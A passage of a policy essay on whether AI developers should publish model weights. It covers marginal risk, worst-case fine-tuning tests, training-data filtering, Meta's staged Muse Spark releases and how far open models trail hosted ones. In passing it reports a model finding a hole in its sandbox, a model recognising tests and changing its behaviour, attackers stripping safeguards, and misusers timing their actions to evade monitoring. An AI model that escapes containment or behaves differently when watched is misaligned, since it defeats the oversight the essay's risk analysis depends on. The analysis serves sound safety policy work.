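Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the best-known case against withholding weights. In a 2024 letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he called open source necessary for a positive AI future because it gives more people access to AI and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026, he describes a world in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins in court even when wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he thinks, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and says the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

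If he is right, holding back can be irreversible too, so option value can be a reason to release as well as a reason to wait. A company or government that gains a decisive advantage while others wait may use it to stay ahead, and publishing the weights afterwards won't restore the balance. The OECD describes a similar difficulty with climate policy. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they may also be unable to reverse the damage warming does while they wait for better science.

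It's easy to add this to the formula. If waiting brings an expected lasting cost of k, hosting first is better when

pq(L − b − g) > g + k.

With L = 200 and perfect detection, publishing at once becomes the better policy if k exceeds 5.3.

The disagreement is then about the size of k. One company hosting one model for a few months probably adds very little to the concentration of power, especially if others are publishing similar models. If every leading company permanently withheld every capable model, k could be enormous. Zuckerberg's examples are mostly about this second situation, so they are much less persuasive as a reason to skip a short hosted period.

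He also argues against short delays. He thinks even a two-month lead is very valuable because companies copy one another so fast, and that slowing American releases by a month could let foreign models get ahead. He allows that taking more time to deal with new risks might be safer if American laboratories had a larger lead. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that it can strengthen critical systems without delaying the public release.

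Much of what he wants doesn't require open weights. Meta plans to offer free hosted versions to billions of people, which would also give them superintelligent lawyers. Open weights add independence from the company and its government. Anthropic's customers lacked that independence when they lost Fable 5 overnight.

His treatment of biological and chemical weapons is less convincing. He observes that people have long been able to make harmful compounds and have rarely done so, and he would adjust the strategy if cases of harm began to emerge. But a company that publishes weights can adjust only its later releases, and the people who caused the first cases would still have the model they used.

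Meta also has something to gain. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had mixed open and proprietary releases over the previous year, that its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it probably hopes openness will set it apart and win it political support. These interests are a reason to check Meta's estimate of k, though they don't make the argument about power wrong.

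Independent researchers argue that withholding weights can also hinder science. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies regularly retire hosted models, which stops others from repeating experiments on them. Safety filters can also interfere with research. One group that used language models to simulate human behaviour needed a model without filters, because people sometimes write toxic things.

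Kapoor and colleagues also worry about monoculture, in which many products depend on the same few models and fail together. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that put much of the world's computing at risk. Open weights may reduce the danger because people adapt them in different ways, but an uncorrected flaw in a popular open-weight model can also spread to models built from it.

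A year's delay would only postpone most of this research, which is roughly what g measures. But some needs can't wait. Willison recounts that when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its servers, its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. If no capable open-weight model had existed at the time, releasing one a year later would not have helped them.

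### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

A government arguably needs better evidence to forbid publishing weights than a developer needs to host its own model first. A ban burdens everyone and may stay in place for years, while the developer is choosing only for itself and can change its mind.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, proposes a demanding standard for blocking a model's release. A government would need clear evidence that publication would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with hosted models and other available tools, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country or website. By catastrophic he means harm that kills large numbers of people or does comparable damage to society, which excludes fraud, abuse and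 ordinary product failures. This standard would presumably allow the release of the chatbot that encourages self-harm, which he would deal with through duties on the companies that build products and the people who misuse them.

Buytaert firmly supports open weights, but he accepts that irreversibility is the best argument against them and that a release could be the last moment anyone has meaningful control. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed his threshold, though he believed one eventually would.

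The test requires a government to have clear evidence before publication, but for the harms with the lowest q this evidence may not exist until afterwards. A government that applied the test faithfully could therefore allow a release that went on to cause the harm it had feared. Buytaert could answer that the alternative is to ban models on suspicion, which would hand control of AI to a few large companies without necessarily making anyone safer.

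Requiring a temporary hosted period might be a reasonable compromise. It is less restrictive than a ban and can produce some of the missing evidence, so the standard of proof for requiring it could be lower. Buytaert's test seems about right for a permanent ban but too strict for a delay of a few months.

### Marginal risk

Buytaert's comparison with existing tools comes from the idea of marginal risk, which has shaped the debate over open weights since 2024. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what hosted models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. If a model explains how to pick a lock and a search engine does it equally well, the model's marginal risk for burglary is close to zero, even if its answer looks alarming.

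*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method for estimating the risk that publishing a model's weights would add. An analyst describes the threat precisely, then estimates the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence on what publishing the weights would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta gathered evidence on the added risk by studying whether the model helped volunteers to attack computers or plan the use of weapons.

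Kapoor and colleagues reviewed past studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that the studies mostly didn't establish the marginal risk. They think this explains why the debate was so heated, because studies that covered different steps and made different assumptions seemed to contradict one another. Weak evidence of risk is different from evidence that the risk is low, and they claim low marginal risk only in some cases.

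The NTIA adopted the approach in its 2024 report and made it stricter. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater with open weights than with a closed model, greater than with other technologies or smaller AI models, and greater than with weights that are already public. It concluded that risks meeting all three conditions are difficult to assess on current evidence, because most research examines models that developers have already released. Such research provides a baseline but relatively little evidence about the risk a future model will add.

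The NTIA applies the same conditions to benefits, which people often forget when they argue from marginal risk. Suppose that 70% of the harm from a model would happen anyway through other models. L then falls from 200 to 60, and publishing at once seems to become the better choice. But if other models can do the harm, they can probably provide many of the benefits as well. If b and g also fall by 70%, the condition for hosting first becomes

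0.05q(60 − 3 − 1.2) > 1.2,

and hosting first wins again when q exceeds 0.43. Existing alternatives favour immediate publication only to the extent that they replace the model's harms more fully than its benefits.

### When the baseline moves

Each release also changes what the next one is compared with. Suppose that eight developers publish in turn, and that each model raises the total risk by 10% over the level that the previous release left behind. Every developer can honestly report a small marginal risk, but together they multiply the total by

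1.1^8 ≈ 2.14.

In a series of open-weight releases, each model can look only slightly more dangerous than the one before. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog that fails to notice slowly heating water, and warns that many small increases in risk could end with the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the concern.

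The NTIA's definition requires that a risk exceed that of weights already public, so the baseline moves as more weights are released. The agency had a practical reason for this, since restrictions work best on models that developers have not yet published. It also cautioned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. Even so, an analyst who applies only the three conditions would approve all eight releases if each 10% step seemed tolerable.

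One remedy is to measure each release against a fixed starting point as well as the previous model. The eighth developer would then have to justify a total increase of 114%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests a milder remedy, which is to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Better defences can also offset part of each increase, which would make the total grow more slowly than the multiplication implies.

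Developers can reasonably reply that if people can already download a model with the same abilities, withholding another protects almost nobody, and users lose whatever the new model does better. OpenAI was in roughly this position in 2019, when several groups had already replicated GPT-2. The eighth developer in the example can't restore the risk level that existed before the first release.

The reply is right about true equivalents, and it puts most of the responsibility on whoever first publishes a dangerous ability. The framework similarly reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best hosted ones and requires much less of those well behind. But the eighth model in the example adds 10% of its own, so it isn't a true equivalent. If each of the eight developers excuses its own 10% by pointing to the others, the total still doubles.

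A developer that justifies an open-weight release by saying that equivalent models are already available should be able to name one with the same dangerous abilities that people can already download and run about as cheaply. A hosted model with the same abilities is a poor equivalent, because its risks can still be corrected, and publishing the weights of a similar model makes those risks permanent. A downloadable model that needs a server full of expensive chips is not equivalent to one that runs on a laptop.

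## What developers can do before release in place of recall

A developer that publishes weights has to settle its doubts about a model beforehand. It can make the most dangerous version it knows how to make and test how dangerous that version is. It can also try to build protection into the weights, or host the model for a while before publishing the weights.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has the fullest current advice on combining these measures. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Z.AI publishes weights, so it has an interest in showing that developers can do so responsibly, but it also knows the practical difficulties firsthand.

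### Attacking one's own model

Safety tests of a hosted model can examine it as customers will use it, with its refusals and filters in place. For an open-weight model, Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to measure what a well-resourced group could get the model to do by modifying its weights. Testers can estimate this better by modifying the model themselves, because prompting the finished model shows only the minimum it can do.

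OpenAI carried out the best-known test of this kind in 2025, before releasing its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. On July 11 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that he was postponing the launch for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", and that OpenAI was new to this. OpenAI released the two models, called gpt-oss, on August 5.

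*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers, training gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and computer security. They then compared the results with those of other developers' open-weight models and o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models at the time.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards, so it had some reason to think that outsiders could not raise gpt-oss to that level either. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but the researchers did not think it substantially advanced the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

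*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both open-weight models, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang reads OpenAI as concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities, which sounds more alarming than the researchers' own wording.

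The comparison with DeepSeek and Moonshot is a better argument for publishing the weights than the comparison with o3, because anyone could already download DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, while OpenAI could still ban people who misused o3. When several models score close to the experts, it is also hard to tell from the test which would be more help in a real laboratory.

OpenAI's study was still more demanding than Meta's weapons study of Llama 3.1 405B, which mentioned no version fine-tuned to help with weapons. OpenAI's researchers also know more about training models than almost any attacker, so their failure to reach the "High" level is some evidence that attackers would fail too. But the researchers had to finish before the launch, while an attacker can work on the same weights for years and use methods invented after 2025.

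Developers therefore need to define "worst case". Zhang argues that they should state in advance which attacker a test represents, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before a trial begins. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A finding of "no serious risk" may hold for a student with one rented chip and a free month but not for a state laboratory with a ten-year budget.

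Better definitions won't remove all the doubt. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. That month, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model, so it can keep looking for evidence of that risk and change the safeguards if it finds any. An open-weight developer with the same doubt has to decide on release before it learns any more.

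### How bad a result should stop a release

Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to set a stricter limit on dangerous abilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones. They would judge an ability by where the model will be used, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Publishing the weights puts the model into more settings and within reach of more attackers, but it can also help defenders, who can adapt the model to their own systems. Whether a model is acceptable might therefore depend on how well prepared a society is.

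Suppose a company refuses to host any model that scores above 70 on a test of some dangerous ability. Its new model scores 55 as trained and 66 after the company's own researchers try their best to make it dangerous, so the company can host it. But if outsiders with better tools may add another 10 points over the next few years, the company should publish a model's weights only when the most dangerous version its researchers can make scores 60 or less. It should therefore not publish the weights of this model.

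*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives no numbers of this kind and recommends a holistic judgement instead. This is understandable, because nobody can measure society's resilience precisely, but it also gives a company that wants to release a model's weights a lot of discretion to decide that the risk is acceptable.

One proposal sorts release decisions into three zones. A developer may publish a "green" model in full if its risk would remain broadly acceptable after others modified it. A "yellow" model calls for a more restricted option, such as access for vetted researchers or a period of hosting while the developer assesses the weights. The developer suspends the release of a "red" model. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the proposal can recommend only measures by the wider ecosystem.

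The framework leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse than hosting does. That is hard to reconcile with an incident at OpenAI in 2026, when a long-running model found a hole in its sandbox. OpenAI could pause the model because it ran every copy. If others had been running the same weights, each of them would have had to notice the problem and stop their own copy.

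### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model trained to refuse requests for certain information usually still contains that information. A developer can avoid this problem by making sure the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models learned from the full collection of text, and others learned from it after the researchers had removed biology documents that might help somebody make a weapon. A simple filter searched for suspicious terms, and a more careful classifier then checked the documents it flagged. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

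The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The models substantially resisted this training. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had generally failed within a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed existing methods by more than a factor of ten. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks.

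Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on. An attacker with much more text might get further. But someone has to find and assemble that text, and a group that can do so probably needs the model's help less than most.

*Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a search tool. Meta's latest open-weight model has 816 billion weights, nearly 120 times as many as the models in that study, and a model that large may be able to infer some of the removed information from the science that remains. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers have not yet established which training texts produce which abilities, or how to identify the relevant texts reliably on a large scale.

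Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Knowledge about making a particular virus more dangerous is found in a fairly small body of specialised writing. Computer security is harder to filter, because programmers need to understand a weakness to repair it, and a model that had never read about weaknesses would write worse code. Filtering would do even less to stop a chatbot from flattering its users or encouraging despair. Such faults can come from the way a developer rewards answers in later training, as they did with GPT-4o, so there may be no set of documents to remove.

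Filtering also makes the model less useful to legitimate scientists. A filtered model that is no worse at unrelated tasks may still be much worse at related ones, and someone developing a vaccine may want the papers that the filter removed. A company that wants to serve these scientists through a hosted model and also publish weights might have to train two models. To avoid this, researchers have tried concentrating selected abilities in a separate module during training, which the developer could keep on its own servers while publishing the rest. So far this has worked only in small models.

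According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI also filtered that model's training data, reusing filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially on biological threats. Its worst-case tests therefore measured a model that already had some of this protection, so other developers can't use the results to judge what would happen without it.

### Making the weights harder to change

A developer that has already trained its model can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer trains the model further while simulating attempts to remove the safeguards, and adjusts the weights so that the attempts achieve less. The aim is for removal to take nearly as much effort as training a new model.

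*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reviews the research and finds that a small amount of further training often removes current safeguards. A technique called unlearning is meant to delete knowledge from a finished model, but it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and researchers have repeatedly recovered it. Even where unlearning succeeds, a capable model can relearn the deleted information from a user's prompt.

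Tests can also make these defences look more durable than they are, because a safeguard may withstand every attack its designers thought of and then fail against a slightly different one. A developer that publishes weights on the strength of such a test cannot recall them if the safeguard later fails. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore want developers to state the wider uncertainty when they report the remaining risk of an open-weight model.

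*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems across training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and the monitoring of models after release. They include building durable safeguards and testing them properly. The list is a reason to doubt any claim that a developer has made a set of weights safe, since the people who study this most closely don't yet agree on how to check.

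Some researchers hope to keep some control over released models by encrypting the weights. The weights would run only after an authorised computer had unlocked them, so a developer could in principle stop a model by withholding the keys. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model. If it did, the model would be closer to a hosted model than an open-weight one, even though it ran on users' hardware, and users who value independence from the developer would have good reason to object.

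Others want to mark the weights so that investigators can trace a modified model to its source. People can defeat these marks with some effort. The marks don't stop misuse, but they make it a little harder to do anonymously and could help the developer learn which release caused a problem.

Zhang reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and the NTIA both regard restricting the public release of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that neither has a clear procedure for deciding when to do so. Concordia AI and Z.AI consider filtering one of the strongest protections for weights that a developer does publish. Together, these views suggest that a developer with a very dangerous model should not expect training techniques to make it safe to publish.

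### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Hosting a model before publishing its weights is better than publishing them immediately if discovering problems early would prevent enough harm to outweigh the benefits of openness lost by waiting. Meta, which had published Llama weights to everyone at once, adopted something like this policy in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark, as a hosted model |
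| August 10 | Weights of the much smaller Muse Glimmer, with a promise to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2 |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3, with no decision announced on its weights |
| October 15 | Weights of Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented Muse Spark as the first of a new family of models. People could use it in the Meta AI assistant, and selected customers got a private preview of the API, but nobody could download it. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called this a sharp break with the company's past. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said there were plans to open-source future versions.

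Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* contains the clearest safety reason for holding the weights back. Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards probably reached "high risk" in chemistry and biology under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the company's rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to launch. It could not rule out that public use would materially contribute to the threats the framework describes. After adding safeguards, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and launched the model in Meta AI.

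Those safeguards included trained refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of possible attackers. Downloaded weights would include only the refusals, which users can remove. Outside testers had also found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta patched most of them in Meta AI before the launch. The lower rating therefore applied to Muse Spark on Meta's servers, and not automatically to its weights.

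Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tasks that represent the main obstacles for an attacker. The comparison gives some indication of how much danger releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added.

| Obstacle | Muse Spark | Best of the three open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

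By these figures, publishing Muse Spark in April might have added little in biology, where people could already download a slightly better model, but rather more in chemistry. The argument depends heavily on one competitor, because the other two open-weight models scored zero on chemical threats and no more than 29 on biological ones.

In the April assessment, Meta also tested Muse Spark as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. It complied with 26% of the harmful requests in one set, compared with about 10% for GPT-5.4 and about 8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta treated most of its agent tests as a baseline for the future, because they involved an attacker misusing tools connected to the model, which the current version of Meta AI did not allow. That restriction would not protect an open-weight release, because people who download a model can connect whatever tools they like.

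Meta knew that its verdicts depended on the setting in which a model was used. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* assesses a mode in which several agents work on a question together, and focuses on the tests most relevant to how Meta deployed that mode. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next version of the model. Publishing the weights changes the setting more than either the new mode or the new version did, so it calls for at least as much new testing.

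Meta published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, before it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that it can run on a laptop. On the day it published Muse Glimmer, Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta published them a little over nine weeks later.

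Muse Spark Open differs slightly from the model Meta had been hosting. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta gave version 1.2 further safety training for use outside the controls on Meta's own services. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) gives Meta's reason, that others can modify and deploy an open-weight model on their own. Meta also said that the model passed release criteria based on its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

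More safety training is a sensible precaution against accidents. It protects much less against deliberate misuse, where the risk depends on how dangerous the model becomes once someone removes that training. Neither Mint nor Arab 48 mentions any test of modified versions like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If version 1.2 was still "high risk" without safeguards, Meta has published it with the protection that is easiest to remove. Meta may have had good reason to do so, since other open-weight models had also improved in the six months since April. Comparing a deliberately modified Muse Spark Open with the strongest models that people could already download would help test that justification.

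A model's size offers less protection than it once did. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight expensive data-centre chips. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, about twice as many, but it uses only 42 billion for each token, and Mint reports that Meta optimised it to run on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Together they can have up to a terabyte of memory, enough to hold all the weights at one byte each. A small firm with two such machines could keep using the model after every cloud company had dropped it.

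Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* describes a new arrangement at Meta under which the board decides whether new models meet safety criteria that the board itself has approved. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be solely responsible for how superintelligence develops. A second opinion matters more when a release can't be reversed, but directors answer to shareholders, who also benefit from a popular release.

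### One step behind the frontier

TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta is keeping its more advanced system, Muse Wonder, to itself. Wang said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would ever publish the model's weights.

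If this becomes a habit, Meta will have some months before each open-weight release to see how people use a hosted model from the same family, which questions it gets wrong and which jailbreaks are popular. Meta will also lose less if it decides not to release the weights, because it can keep earning money from the hosted version. In 2023 and 2024, it had no comparable record of customers using a Llama model before it released the weights.

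However, part of this experience comes from other models. Muse Spark 1.0 had been in use for six months by October, but version 1.2 had been in use for less time, and the version with the added safety training may have had no public use. To get the full benefit of a hosted period, a developer should host the exact weights it plans to publish, because even training meant to improve a model can introduce new faults.

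Competition also limits how long a company will wait. Arab 48 reports that in Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark, while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 85. France's Mistral AI also hopes to challenge Chinese dominance among open-weight models with its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to TechCentral.ie. A company that is already behind will lose more from each further month of hosting its model without releasing the weights. It may tell itself that rivals have made the delay pointless, even if their models lack the dangerous abilities of its own.

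Z.AI, one of those rivals, reports a more deliberate sequence for GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations. This account comes from Z.AI's own statement, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI helped to write, repeats it as a good example. The sequence resembles the staged release of GPT-2, except that OpenAI published weights at every stage.

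### What misusers do while they wait

A hosted period works best for faults that ordinary customers run into. Its months of real conversations are also a valuable check on laboratory results if a model behaves differently under test. The testing company Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model the company had previously examined. Meta found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, though in none that concerned dangerous abilities.

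Deliberate misuse is different because misusers can choose when to act. If they expect the weights to come out soon, they can avoid the provider's monitoring and bans by waiting. The coming release of Muse Spark 1.2's weights was public knowledge from August 10.

Suppose ten people want to misuse a hosted model, and the provider has a 10% chance of noticing each of them. If all ten try, and the chances are independent, the provider notices at least one with probability

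1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

If seven of them wait for the weights, the probability falls to

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27.

In the earlier example of a harmful model, hosting first was worth doing for the information alone only if it had at least a 43% chance of revealing the harm. Here, because seven of the ten wait, that chance falls from well above 43% to well below it. Those seven are also likely to be the most careful and patient, so the provider learns mostly about the least competent. If it sees very little misuse and takes this as a reason to publish, it has drawn the wrong conclusion from the absence of the seven.

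The delay still prevents some harm until release, because people who are waiting for the model aren't misusing it. A developer could make waiting less attractive by not promising the weights in advance, or by promising them only if further tests go well. This would annoy Meta's customers, many of whom want to plan around an open-weight model, but a firm promise defeats much of the purpose of the hosted period.

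A developer can't learn from watching its customers what patient attackers would do, so it has to ask people to act as attackers. While the developer still controls access, vetted testers can work with a version that has no filters or refusals and try to modify it. They should preferably do this on the developer's machines, since LLaMA leaked within a week after Meta let approved researchers download it.

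## Adaptation by defenders and institutions when the model cannot be changed

Testing before release will miss some dangers, and some developers will publish weights despite the dangers they find. But iterative deployment also promises that society will adjust to new models, and people can do that even when nobody can change the model, though doing so in time is difficult. For example, a bank can confirm large transfers by phone, whichever model wrote the fraudulent email.

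### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She explains that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any particular level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a top computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip in a couple of years. A government that wanted to stop novices from getting help to hack the power grid would have to watch more and more people with cheaper and cheaper equipment. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

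Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before an AI ability spreads. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Operators of power grids and water systems could rework their security, software companies could build the latest AI into defensive tools, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She offers these examples only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

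She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, as they do when they host a model before publishing its weights, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier. She thinks the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had begun by 2025, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of giving such help.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible preparations by when they interrupt a harm. Avoidance makes an ability harder to use dangerously, even though people have it. Defence blocks or reduces the initial harm once somebody has misused the ability, and remedies limit the damage that follows. The table applies these categories to two threats.

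| | Attack on a hospital's network | Release of an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Police pursue gangs that sell stolen access | DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders |
| Defence | The hospital repairs flaws and isolates infected machines | Monitoring detects the outbreak early, and people wear protective equipment |
| Remedy | Staff restore records from backups | Hospitals treat the sick, and companies produce a vaccine |

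None of these measures depends on who controls the model. The paper argues that society needs them because limits on models can fail, block good uses along with bad ones, and become less feasible as smaller groups learn to train advanced systems. It predicts that some adaptation will happen by itself, but argues that adapting enough will take foresight and a lot of money.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that governments could stop capable models from spreading, and they warn that trying would leave control of AI with a few companies whose failures would affect everyone. They would put most defences downstream of the model. For example, an email filter can catch phishing messages whether a criminal wrote them with an open-weight model, a hosted one or no AI.

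Adaptation works well against threats that people already face, because banks and email companies have staff, money and good reasons to respond. It is a less convincing answer to a rare catastrophe that no company is paid to prevent. Toner says her argument does not cover AI systems escaping human control, since people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

A buffer also helps people prepare only for abilities that an earlier model has already shown. If a mistake in its own training leads an open-weight chatbot to encourage despairing users to hurt themselves, the best hosted models may not have the same fault, in which case nobody will have had months to prepare for it.

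### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The length of the buffer depends partly on how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best hosted ones. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated this lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Epoch's figure was about four months by June 2026. The later figure comes from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score for general ability.

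*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in computer security alone. It compares the release dates of recent open-weight models with those of hosted models that performed about as well on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience in security.

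The researchers also had the models attack simulated company networks by themselves. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks had no defenders.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on a separate set of evaluations and found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June (CAISI, 2026).

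| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, computer security | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

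AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and defenders now have less time than they did then. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that the lag will stay at about six months, as it has for several years, but it seems to be shrinking in computer security.

A general index can also overstate how much warning people get of a particular danger. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in security than overall. A developer can widen such a difference on purpose. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained the next version, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

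In July AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement made in April by two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 nearly did so on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to attack flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack on a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the lag was again about four months.

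At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Claude.

### Repairing software and screening DNA

Whether four months is long enough depends on the defence. Suppose that a security flaw affects 100,000 systems, and that each month half of those still vulnerable get the repair. After four months,

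100,000 × 0.5^4 = 6,250

systems remain vulnerable, and after seven months about 780 do. If defenders find the flaw only three months into a four-month buffer, 50,000 systems are still vulnerable when attackers get the model.

These numbers are invented, and real organisations vary widely in how quickly they update. Many browsers update themselves within days, while a hospital may keep an old scanner running for years because replacing its software would mean testing the whole machine again. A buffer that is ample for the browser could therefore be nearly useless for the scanner.

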